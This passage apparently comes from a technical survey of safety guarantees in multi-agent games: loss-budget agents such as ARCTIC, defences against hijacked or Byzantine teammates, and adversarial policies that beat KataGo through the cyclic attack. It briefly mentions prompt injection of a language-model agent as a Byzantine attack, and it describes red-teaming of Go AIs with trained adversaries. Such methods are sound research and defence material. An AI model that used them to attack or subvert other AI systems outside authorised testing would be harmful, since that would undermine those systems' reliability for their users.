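The co-player in the worked example copied the agent's *probability* of cooperating. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that the trusting belief also assumes this kind of copying. It resembles a belief that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and can also see the agent's intended mixed strategy. They took the idea from research on "translucent" players, who may detect each other's intention to defect. In most games, though, a co-player sees only the action that the agent drew.

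A suspicious version of tit-for-tat defects in round 1 and then copies the agent's last action. Until the agent first cooperates, this co-player is indistinguishable from a permanent defector. The agent loses 1/4 each time it cooperates with a permanent defector, so to lose no more than ε over the whole match, it can cooperate at most 4ε times on average. The chance that it ever cooperates with the suspicious player is therefore at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, at least 96% of matches consist entirely of mutual defection, however long they last.

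This limit applies to every agent with that guarantee, including ARCTIC. Giving up a little safety yields only a proportionally small chance of cooperation, rather than the exponential return given by the bound. To be certain of starting cooperation, the agent needs a budget of 1/4, the same amount that ordinary tit-for-tat risks by cooperating in round 1.

The difficulty disappears if the co-player cooperates first. Ordinary tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1, which gives the agent a gift of 3/4. This is enough for an agent with no initial budget to cooperate from round 2 onward.

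Agents can also build cooperation by taking risks that are small but visible. *Starting Small and Commitment*, an economics paper, models two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who jointly decide how much is at stake. In the most efficient equilibria, the partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first. Some animals may do something similar. *Monk parakeets ‘test the waters’ when forming new relationships* cites earlier work on vampire bats, in which females who were strangers groomed each other before they shared food, which is a greater sacrifice.

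A partner can see a small favour but not a 4% chance of a large one, so the loss-budget approach may suit games with degrees of cooperation better than the two-action games in which Roman and colleagues tested it.

### How the trained agents performed

Roman and colleagues first simulated ARCTIC with exact best responses, then trained neural networks to approximate it using A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. To make the trusting belief true during training, they gave the opponent the sum of both players' rewards while the agent's recent level of cooperation was at least x = 0.5, and only its own reward otherwise. They also gave the network the current budget as an input.

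The table shows average scores over 100 rounds, from three training runs and 300 matches. The maximin total is 25 in both games. Permanent mutual cooperation would earn 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt. The "unprotected cooperator" is an agent trained with the trusting belief alone, and the "ordinary learner" is unmodified A3C. The adversary almost always defected.

| Agent | Co-player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
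|---|---|---|---|
| ARCTIC, initial budget 0 | adversary | 24.82 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, initial budget 1 | adversary | 24.64 | 24.60 |
| Unprotected cooperator | adversary | 9.89 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary learner | adversary | 25.00 | 0.13 |
| ARCTIC, initial budget 0 | its own kind | 34.12 | 27.02 |
| ARCTIC, initial budget 1 | its own kind | 45.35 | 73.36 |
| Unprotected cooperator | its own kind | 55.21 | 98.66 |
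| Ordinary learner | its own kind | 25.01 | 99.53 |

ARCTIC worked as intended against the adversary. By contrast, the ordinary learner in the Stag Hunt had learned to hunt stag without any encouragement, and it earned almost nothing against the adversary.

ARCTIC also cooperated with partners that would cooperate first. It earned 57.84 against the unprotected cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94.31 against the ordinary learner in the Stag Hunt. Those partners earned less, 46.72 and 78.61, because ARCTIC sometimes defected on them.

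The results are weak in self-play. Two agents with budgets of zero both play the maximin strategy, so neither gives the other a gift and both budgets stay at zero. Cooperation can start only by accident, through the 5% random actions in the exact simulations or a trained network's occasional mistakes. In the Stag Hunt, such accidents raised the score by only two points over maximin play, whereas two ordinary learners earned nearly 100.

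An initial budget of 1 helps a great deal. In the Stag Hunt, it lowered the score against the adversary by 0.25 points and raised the self-play score by 46. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it lowered the first by 0.18 and raised the second by 11. The remaining gap to 75 is partly due to the choice of x = 0.5, since an agent that treats cooperating half the time as enough has no reason to cooperate more. Two players who each cooperate half the time earn 50.

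The network averaged 24.82 against the adversary, slightly below the 25 that the exact algorithm guarantees against any opponent when the initial budget is zero. That score means the network cooperated about 0.7 times per match with an opponent that had given it nothing to risk. Nothing in the training method limits the size of such a breach. The network receives the budget as an input and has learned roughly how to use it, but nobody computed a certificate for the result. An opponent that cooperated for a while and then turned hostile might find situations where the network risks far more than its budget. In a matrix game, a designer could prevent this by capping the network's cooperation probability at 4k just before it draws its action, but no equally simple cap exists for a long Markov game.

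### Would tit-for-tat have done better?

Roman and colleagues used tit-for-tat as an opponent in their simulations but didn't report its scores as a player, which are easy to calculate. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat loses 1/4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it scores 24.75 in both games, which is between ARCTIC's scores with the two initial budgets. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt.

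Accidents do more harm to tit-for-tat, because one mistaken defection sets off repeated retaliation. If each intended action in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a 5% chance of being reversed, two tit-for-tat players average about 52 points over 100 rounds. That's still more than any version of ARCTIC earned in self-play.

Tit-for-tat also does well on repeated policy regret, a newer measure that allows for the co-player's reactions. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Liu and colleagues use as an example, each player gets 0.2 per round for mutual defection and 0.6 for mutual cooperation. Two learners that minimise ordinary regret end up with 0.2, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 and their repeated policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

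One reason to prefer a loss budget to tit-for-tat is that an agent that keeps within its budget never loses more than that amount, whatever the payoffs. Tit-for-tat's guarantee requires T + S ≥ 2P.

A small budget grows only if T − P > P − S, which is the condition for tit-for-tat to be safe, rearranged (apart from the borderline case). So in a repeated two-action dilemma where defecting is the safe action, a small budget can grow into cooperation only in games where tit-for-tat is already safe. In the other games, the budget protects the agent, but small risks won't get cooperation started. The case for ARCTIC rests mostly on games where nobody can write down a tit-for-tat strategy, and ARCTIC has not yet been tried in those games.

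### Knowing v and recognising cooperation

Roman and colleagues list several obstacles to using ARCTIC in larger games. The agent needs to know the maximin value, as in the earlier ledger methods. If its estimate is too low, it counts gifts it never received and uses them to cooperate with a defector. If its estimate is too high, mutual defection puts it further into debt every round, and it may never cooperate.

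ARCTIC also needs a clear definition of cooperation. For larger games, Roman and colleagues propose that a player count the other as cooperative whenever its own reward exceeds v. This rule works perfectly in the two small dilemmas, where a player gets more than 1/4 exactly when the other cooperates. In a game with delayed or random rewards, a player could mistake good luck for cooperation, or miss cooperation that pays off only much later.

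There may also be more than one way to cooperate. Loftin and Oliehoek give an example in which Alice and Bob earn 2 if they choose the same one of two options and 0 if they choose differently. Bob has already settled on one of the two, and if Alice ever picks the other, he switches permanently to a third option that gives 1 whatever she does. Alice doesn't know which option Bob prefers, so she can do no better than guess, which earns her 3/2 on average. Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable to imagine a real partner falling back on such a "safety" strategy after a bad start.

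A cautious opening can be such a bad start. Suppose ARCTIC, with no initial budget and cooperation limited to 4k, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a grim trigger player, who cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects. The agent defects in round 1 and earns 1. It then spends its gift of 3/4 on cooperating for three rounds, but the co-player no longer cooperates. After 100 rounds the agent has 25 points, so the guarantee holds, but an agent that opened by cooperating would have 75.

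In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024), an agent learns what counts as cooperation by watching members of a population play with one another before it joins in. The paper assumes that each member has low regret, and that any two do nearly as well together as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. The agent then needs far fewer observations than it would need to imitate the members' full strategies. But an adversary has no reason to satisfy these assumptions, so the agent would still need a budget for the case where its new partner isn't a member.

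### Accepting an unfair share

The guarantee also allows a self-interested co-player to keep nearly all the gains from cooperation. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't be pushed below v − ε but may accept less than its fair share as long as it gets more than v.

The outcome can be lopsided in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1/4 and the co-player repeats the sequence cooperate, defect, defect. The budget rises by 1/2 and then falls by 1/4 twice, so it is always large enough for the agent to cooperate in the next round. The agent averages 1/4 per round, which is its maximin value. The co-player averages 11/12, compared with the 3/4 that each would get from mutual cooperation. If the agent played tit-for-tat against the same sequence, both players would average 5/12, and a self-interested co-player would then do better to cooperate.

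A designer can choose what to guarantee. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) evaluates a strategy by the lowest payoff it gets when the co-player tries to exploit it. In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a co-player who knows when the match will end can gain only by defecting in the last round. Tit-for-tat's minimum against self-interested opponents is therefore 74.25, three times its minimum of 24.75 against adversarial ones. An agent that plans only for the worst case can't take advantage of this difference.

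In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), cooperation depends on agents that give in to extortion. The agents train against a varied pool of opponents, and learn to infer an opponent's policy during a game and play a best response to it. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, where the other player makes giving in the victim's best option but keeps most of the gains. Each agent learns to extort the other, and this mutual pressure leads both to cooperate. A minimum of v wouldn't necessarily interfere, since a victim of extortion can still receive v or more. But it wouldn't protect the agent's share of the gains against an extortionist that had stopped learning.

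Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, try to prevent exploitation more directly. Their agents promote cooperation by giving gifts to other players, taking into account the relationship they infer from those players' behavior. (A gift here is something an agent deliberately gives away, not a payoff above v that it happens to receive.) Their evidence that the agents avoid exploitation is experimental, and the paper doesn't limit the total an agent can lose to a co-player that feigns friendship.

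### Caution as an obstacle to cooperation

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that have learned to cooperate in the Stag Hunt often stop. While learning, an agent's partner sometimes hunts hare just to explore. The agent can't distinguish this from betrayal, so it becomes less willing to hunt stag. Once its willingness falls below a critical level, both agents settle permanently on hare.

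Ganguly and colleagues prove, using a normal approximation, that making the agent risk-averse worsens the problem, although it seems a natural remedy. Suppose hunting stag yields 1 or 0, depending on the partner, and hunting hare always yields 1/2. An agent that maximizes its average payoff hunts stag if it believes its partner will do so with probability at least 1/2. A risk-averse agent subtracts a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the payoff. This penalty is zero for hare, so with a penalty weight of 0.2, the agent must be about 60% sure that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same. With extreme risk aversion, it becomes a maximin player and always hunts hare.

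ARCTIC avoids part of this problem because its loss budget is a limit rather than a penalty. In the Stag Hunt of the earlier examples, an agent is as cautious as a maximin player until the budget reaches 1/4. It can then play any strategy and no longer has to give up average payoff for safety.

Ganguly and colleagues apply caution to the learning process instead. Their algorithm, RATTL, estimates the probability p̂ that the partner will cooperate and multiplies each learning step by

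1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)),

where β now sets the degree of caution. The agent learns most slowly when the partner is hardest to predict. In their experiments, it kept cooperating nearly 100% of the time with partners noisy enough to make ordinary learners give up. But an agent that is slow to react to noise is also slow to react to a partner that has really turned hostile. RATTL has no ledger to tell the agent when it has lost enough.

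## Protecting a team when a member may be hostile

In a common-payoff game, all the agents receive the same reward, so none can gain by defecting. Agents that train together in such a game never play with a partner that tries to make the team fail, so training doesn't reward them for learning strategies that are safe against one.

It can even make them less safe. Suppose an agent and its partner each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The agent can also do the job alone, which earns the team 0.3 whatever the partner does.

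| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays right | 0 | 1 |
| Agent works alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Once the partner has settled on left, the agent earns 1 by playing left, 1/2 by tossing a coin and 0.3 by working alone, so it learns to play left every time. If an attacker later takes control of the partner and plays right every time, the team earns nothing.

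The reward the agent could have guaranteed depends on whether the saboteur sees its choice before acting. If so, the saboteur can spoil every attempt to match, and the agent can do no better than work alone and earn 0.3. If not, the agent can choose by coin toss and earn 1/2 on average. The maximin value v is defined for a co-player who knows the agent's strategy but not the action drawn from it, so here v = 1/2.

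### When the attacker knows the plan

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study the better-informed attacker in games with many steps. In computer science, a "Byzantine" fault is one where a component keeps running and looks normal but may do anything, either because it has broken down or because an attacker has taken it over. One of their examples is a language-model agent hijacked by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the text that the agent reads.

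In one model, a central planner observes the state at each step and announces an action for every member of the team. An unknown group of hostile members sees the whole plan and may replace its own actions. The planner then sees the reward and the next state, but not which actions the members took. Filtering out suspicious messages, a standard defence against Byzantine faults, wouldn't help, because the harmful action has already changed the state.

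The security value of a policy is the expected total reward it earns under the worst possible attack by the hostile group. The highest security value any policy can have is the team's maximin value against that group, again denoted v. If no member is hostile, v is the most the team can earn by cooperating.

Let Q(s, a, u) be the expected reward plus the value of the next state when the team plans a in state s and the hostile members substitute u. Against an attacker who sees the plan,

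V(s) = max_a min_u Q(s, a, u).

Against one who doesn't, V(s) is the value that Littman's minimax-Q computes, with the hostile group as the opponent.

An attacker who sees the plan can choose the most harmful reply to each one, so the team gains nothing by randomising. Sun and Wang prove that the team can then achieve v with one fixed plan for each state and step. They also prove that the attacker can't do more damage to such a policy by remembering the whole history.

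Hiding the plan would raise the guarantee in the matching game from 0.3 to 0.5. But a loyal partner wouldn't know the plan either and couldn't reliably match it, so the team would earn 0.5 with that partner instead of 1.

### Return regret and the response gap

If the planner knew the rules and the hostile group, it could compute v by working backwards from the last step. Sun and Wang ask what it can learn when it knows neither. The team plays K episodes, with the same hostile members throughout. Three quantities describe how it does, each summed over the episodes:

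- **Security regret** is v minus the security value of the policy the team used.
- **Return regret** is v minus the expected reward under the attack that actually took place.
- **The response gap** is the expected reward under the actual attack minus the policy's security value.

It follows from these definitions that

security regret = return regret + response gap.

Suppose the team in the matching game always plans for both members to play left, and a saboteur who sees the plan spoils it in one episode out of ten, at random. The team then expects 0.9 per episode. Its policy has a security value of 0, and v = 0.3. Per episode, the equation reads

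0.3 = −0.6 + 0.9.

The return regret is negative because the team is earning three times what it could guarantee. Its policy is still insecure, because the saboteur could reduce its reward to zero at any time.

### Why a good record is not a certificate

The planner can't observe the response gap, because measuring it would require knowing what a worse attack would have done. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can overcome this limitation. Their proof uses two versions of a one-step game in which the agent chooses left or right and its partner, which is known to be hostile, either cooperates or attacks.

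| | Partner cooperates (both versions) | Partner attacks (version L) | Partner attacks (version R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In version L, playing left protects the agent completely, and in version R, playing right does, so v = 1 in both. If the partner cooperates in every episode, the team earns 1 every time and has no return regret. But its observations are identical in the two versions, so it never learns which action is safe.

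If the agent plays left with probability p, its policy has a security value of p in version L and 1 − p in version R. The two shortfalls from v add up to 1 per episode, or 1,000 over 1,000 episodes. So whatever algorithm the team uses, its expected security regret is at least 500 in at least one version.

A team can therefore have a perfect record against a hostile member and still have no evidence that its policy is secure. The record is evidence of security if the attacker uses its most damaging strategy in every episode, because the response gap is then zero. If the designer knows the rules and the hostile group, the designer can instead compute the security value directly. The poker certificates described earlier also rely on known rules.

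### What the team can still secure

Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected return regret, ignoring logarithms, grows in proportion to

H²S√(AK),

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint plans. This bound holds against every attack that the hostile group can carry out. Security regret has the same bound plus the expected response gap, and the two-version game shows that some such term is unavoidable.

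Before each episode, the algorithm predicts the rewards and next states that would follow from different policies. It keeps a set of candidate models that its earlier predictions haven't ruled out. It then samples a policy from a distribution designed so that the team either receives nearly as much reward as the candidate models predict or gets evidence against those models. The algorithm doesn't try to identify the hostile members or their actions.

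The return bound protects a team that keeps learning. A saboteur might cooperate for a million episodes and then attack, but the team's expected total return over all K episodes still can't fall below Kv by more than the bound. A team that stops learning after training and plays a fixed policy doesn't have this protection. If its policy is insecure, the saboteur can exploit it in every episode.

The bound becomes useful only after very many episodes. In a game with 10 steps, 10 states and nine joint plans, it is 3,000√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. This matches the earlier bound for a two-player game of the same size in which the agent sees its opponent's actions. With Sun and Wang's constants and logarithms included, the bound exceeds the most the team could lose for about the first 200 billion episodes. Actual performance may be much better, but Sun and Wang report no experiments.

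No one has shown how to compute the algorithm's choice of policy efficiently, either. Sun and Wang assume that the team has a procedure for this. Tian and colleagues' algorithm for unseen opponents, which a program can run, also applies if the announced plan counts as part of the state. However, its regret grows faster, in proportion to K^(2/3), and this result covers only attackers who ignore the earlier history of the episode.

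The model also assumes a finite number of states that everyone can see, a central planner who assigns every action, and a hostile group that stays the same. The result therefore doesn't cover an attacker who switches from one member to another. In most multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents act separately on partial observations, and each has to judge for itself whom to trust.

### Forming beliefs about teammates

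*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models a team with a possibly hostile member by giving each agent a hidden type, loyal or hostile. The types are assigned at random at the start of each episode, and an attacker then controls the hostile agent's actions. The other agents know how likely each type is and update their beliefs based on what they observe.

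An agent can use this information in two ways. An *ex ante* policy maximises the average payoff under the initial probabilities, while an *ex interim* policy responds to the agent's current beliefs. Suppose the matching game lasts 100 rounds and the partner is hostile with probability 0.1. A loyal partner always plays left. A hostile partner knows the agent's policy but can't see its current choice.

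| Agent's policy | Total with a loyal partner | Lowest total with a hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Always toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Left until the first mismatch, then toss a coin | 100 | 49.5 | 94.95 |

An agent that responds to evidence gets the full benefit of a loyal partner and scores only half a point below the safe total with a hostile one. But one accidental mismatch by a loyal partner would make the agent choose its moves by coin toss for the rest of the match, and in a game where damage is permanent, one betrayal may ruin the team.

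Li and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for both kinds of policy and that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst attacker. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which can happen only if hostile agents behave differently from loyal ones. If a saboteur cooperates until a decisive moment, its teammates cannot learn from its behavior before then that it is hostile.

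Li and colleagues' training method converges under standard technical assumptions, but the version they tested departs from the theory. It estimates beliefs with a neural network, because updating them exactly would require each agent to know its teammates' policies. The researchers trained teams for a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft II battle with four units against three. They then fixed each team's policies and trained an attacker to control one member at a time and minimise the team's reward.

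In the StarCraft battle, when the team had trained with either of two older methods, a hijacked unit could lure two teammates away from the fight, leaving the remaining unit to face three enemies alone. One of these methods, M3DDPG, was designed for robustness and trains each agent against small worst-case changes in all the others' actions. The team trained with Li and colleagues' method kept its formation, with healthy units shielding damaged ones. Under attack, it scored close to the maximum possible and did as well as a version that was given the hostile member's identity. It also cooperated as well as an ordinary team when there was no attack.

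These are strong results, but the attackers were trained networks, and a better attacker might have done more damage. Li and colleagues also assumed only one attacked agent per episode, though they consider larger groups a straightforward extension.

### What robust training proves and what it measures

In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to control any group of up to k out of n agents, and extend the problem to general-sum Markov games. They prove that an "adversarially robust Nash equilibrium" exists, in which the agents take possible corruption into account, and that a proof-of-concept method for computing it converges under standard assumptions. Their practical training method, ART, has only experimental support.

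*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) models agent failures as a game that includes two imaginary players. The Switcher decides which agent fails and when, and the Adversary decides how the faulty agent behaves. The game has a unique minimax value, and a Q-learning version of the paper's method, MARTA, provably converges.

An attacker may also have a goal other than minimizing the team's reward. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) therefore consider a continuous range of attackers with different objectives. They reduce this range to a finite number of types by grouping attackers according to how a standard cooperative team performs against them. They prove that their procedure for computing the attackers converges, and they test the defending team experimentally.

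| Work | Who may be hostile | Proved | Only measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Wang | One fixed, unknown group | Bounds on return regret, and on security regret up to the response gap | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | One agent per episode | Equilibria exist; training converges under assumptions | Rewards of trained teams under attack |
| Nika and colleagues | Up to k of n agents | A robust equilibrium exists; a proof-of-concept method converges | Performance of ART |
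| MARTA | Whichever agent the Switcher picks | A unique minimax value exists; the Q-learning version converges | Robustness of trained teams |
| Kazari and Dán | An adversary with an unknown objective | The computation of attackers converges | Robustness of trained teams |

The convergence theorems apply to idealised versions of the methods, and none bounds the worst-case loss of a particular trained network. In a general-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may also guarantee less than the maximin value, as in Aumann's game.

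### Partners who keep changing

A loyal partner can also be hard to work with if it is still learning. In Loftin and Oliehoek's earlier example, Bob gives up on Alice after one wrong choice, but their main theorem is about partners who forgive every mistake. They call a partner "open-ended" if the agent can settle on any action at any time and eventually get the same average reward as if it had played that action from the start. Even with such a partner, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to do as well as the best fixed action.

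Previous algorithms tried each action for a while and kept the one that worked. This succeeds if the partner shows its long-run response within a fixed time, but many natural learners take longer to adapt as the match goes on. If the agent has played left 1,000 times against a partner that uses fictitious play, it must play right more than 1,000 times before the partner follows, and a shorter trial would suggest that right never works.

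The proof uses a larger matching game, in which two players choose among N actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It combines two kinds of partner, each designed with full knowledge of the agent's algorithm:

- **If the agent eventually settles on one action,** the partner plays at random until the agent has very probably settled. After that, it cooperates only on the action that the agent is least likely to have chosen. Most of the time the agent has settled on a different action, and it matches in only one round out of N.
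- **If the agent never stops switching,** the partner plays at random until the agent has stuck with its current action for longer than it is likely to. Only then does the partner start matching. The agent nearly always gives up too soon, although any action would have earned it 1 per round in the long run if it had persisted.

With ten actions, such a partner can hold the average reward to about 0.2 for an agent that settles and about 0.1 for one that keeps switching. The bound is weaker for algorithms that may do either, depending on chance, but some partner can still hold their average to about 0.68 or less, when the best fixed action would have earned 1.

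In the same game, an agent that picks one of the ten actions at random in every round earns 0.1 on average against any partner, which equals v. A designer can therefore guarantee a minimum payoff without knowing anything about the partner, but can't guarantee cooperation without assuming something about how the partner adapts. Targeted optimality, for example, applies only to a specified set of partners.

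The theorem allows some very contrived partners. When an algorithm may or may not settle, the partner in the proof might have to make predictions that no computer program could compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with all computable open-ended partners. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only when it makes sense given their beliefs about the agent. For instance, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects a simpler one to do worse. The paper doesn't offer a learning algorithm with guarantees under that assumption.

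### More than two players

Safety is less valuable when several other players can act against the agent. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, a safe strategy guarantees an equal share of the total payoff. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting game to show that this is no longer true with three players. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1.

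An equal share is 0, but an agent that chooses 0 with probability α gets −α on average if both opponents choose 1, and −(1 − α) if both choose 0. Tossing a coin gives it the best worst-case average, so v = −1/2. Following an equilibrium doesn't solve the problem, because everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria, and an agent that follows one while its opponents follow the other gets −1.

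The opponents can hurt the agent without secretly coordinating their choices during play. In the reverse of this game, the player in the minority gets 1 and the other two get −1/2 each. If one opponent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the agent is in the majority whatever it does. It gets −1/2 even if it knows both strategies in advance. Since −1/2 is the lowest payoff in the game, every strategy is safe, so the guarantee is as useless as in the Stag Hunt with the extra punishing move.

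Ge and colleagues find that an agent can secure an equal share in any symmetric zero-sum game, provided all its opponents use the same strategy and that strategy doesn't change too quickly. If the agent used that strategy too, symmetry would give every player 0 on average, so at least one action must earn 0 or more on average. Against fixed opponents, the Hedge learning algorithm finds such an action in the long run.

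When the opponents' strategy drifts, the agent can copy what one of them did in the previous round. Let V be the total drift over T rounds, where each round's drift is the largest change in the agent's expected payoff from any action. Copying earns at least −(V + 1)/T per round on average, so with V = 10 and T = 1,000, the agent loses at most 0.011 per round on average. An algorithm that tracks the best action as it changes can earn more than an equal share, but its possible shortfall from the best action is larger. That shortfall is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), which is about 0.22 here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

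The assumption that every opponent uses the same strategy is nearly true on large gaming platforms. If a platform picks opponents at random from N users, playing them is almost the same as playing copies of the average user. In an n-player game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference in expected payoff is at most 2(n − 2)²/N. For a four-player game on a platform with 10,000 users, this bound is 0.0008. The average user is also unlikely to adapt quickly to one player. However, the argument fails if friends can arrange to play at the same table.

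To test their approach, Ge and colleagues played the voting game against two opponents who each chose 1 with probability 0.51. Always choosing 1 gains about 0.01 per round against them, and always choosing 0 loses about as much. Hedge always settled on 1. Self-play methods modelled on those behind strong poker and mahjong programs settled on 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, even when they started from an exact copy of the opponents' strategy.

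Against a pair of opponents who always choose the other option, both of these strategies lose 1 per round, which is 1/2 below v. A coin toss is safe, and it earns almost exactly 0 against the 51% opponents. Hedge earns 0.01 more against them, but its exploitability is 1/2.

A loss budget limits that risk only loosely, because v is far below what the agent normally earns. Under the rule "risk what you've won in expectation", an ordinary round in which the agent earns 0.01 counts as a gift of 0.51. After 1,000 such rounds the budget is 510 points, although the agent has won only about 10. If the two opponents then start to collude, the agent could lose 1 point per round for 1,020 rounds before the rule required it to play safe.

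## Testing a claim of safety with trained adversaries

Nobody can compute the exact worst case of a strategy for Go or most other games that neural networks play, so researchers search for it by experiment. They freeze the agent's strategy, train an opponent to lower the agent's payoff, and report how the agent does against that opponent. Littman tested his soccer players this way in 1994. An adversarial policy is an opponent's strategy meant to make the agent perform badly, whether or not that strategy would do well against anyone else.

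### What the test can prove

Let τ̂ be the trained opponent's strategy. It is only one of the strategies that the agent might face, so the agent's worst case is at least as bad:

min_τ u(σ, τ) ≤ u(σ, τ̂).

Subtracting both sides from v gives

exploitability(σ) ≥ v − u(σ, τ̂).

A trained opponent therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, which can refute a claim of safety but can't establish one. If v − u(σ, τ̂) is greater than ε by more than the sampling error, the agent is not ε-safe. If the difference is smaller, either the agent is ε-safe or training didn't expose a flaw. To establish safety, a designer needs an upper bound, such as a certificate.

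The usefulness of the test depends on the opponent's training objective. An agent that always hunts stag in the Stag Hunt has an exploitability of 1/4. An opponent trained to maximise its own reward also hunts stag, which gives a lower bound on exploitability of 1/4 − 1 = −3/4. This bound is true but useless. An opponent trained to minimise the agent's payoff hunts hare, which gives a lower bound of exactly 1/4.

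### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

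The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies to its own moves, but it had no access to the network's weights. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers fixed that flaw with a hard-coded rule. A new adversary also beat the patched program, and it won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the rule at 4,096 visits. In its strategy, now called the cyclic attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group and misjudges the danger to the ring, which the adversary then captures.

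The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and people can use it too. In February 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who co-wrote the paper, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, as Choi reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*.

These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Nobody knows which colour wins under perfect play, but if each player takes each colour half the time, the game is symmetric and v is a 50% chance of winning. KataGo wins only 3% of games against an adversary that wins 97%, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

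### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- **Studying known attacks.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this for nine rounds.
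- **A different network.** They built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs used.

After each defence they trained new adversaries. The last column applies the calculation above to their win rates, ignoring sampling error.

| Network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
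| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 47 points |
| KataGo May 2023, known attacks | 4,096 | 47% | 0 |
| KataGo December 2023, known attacks | 4,096 | 65% | 15 points |
| KataGo December 2023, known attacks | 512 | 91% | 41 points |
| KataGo May 2024, known attacks | 65,536 | 56% | 6 points |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 31 points |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
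| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 28 points |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was built for. The May 2023 network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But new adversaries repeatedly beat the defended networks, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train those networks. Most used variants of the cyclic attack. The exception was the adversary with the 91% win rate, which needed 6% as much computing power as its victim. It induces KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating board positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

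More search usually helps the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536 visits. A test result therefore applies only to the settings used in the test.

A failed attack can make a network seem safer than it is, as happened with the network that had nine rounds of training. The adversary that beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. This suggested that a moderate amount of search was enough protection, but another adversary, trained with more computing power, won 42% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits.

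An equally strong player would win half the games, so a 42% win rate doesn't prove that the network is exploitable in the strict sense. It is still alarming, because these adversaries win when the network makes blunders that a human wouldn't. The original cyclic adversary even loses to human amateurs. Tseng and colleagues therefore also use other standards, including whether a program makes game-losing mistakes that people would avoid, and how much computing power it takes to train an adversary that beats it.

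Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, in which a program practises against an opponent with the same blind spots, makes the flaw hard to remove. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, attached little importance to which variant an adversary uses. There are a vast number of cyclic positions, and training puts little pressure on an adversary to find a second weakness once it has found one. Training against many more attacks might work, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

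### Go in 2026

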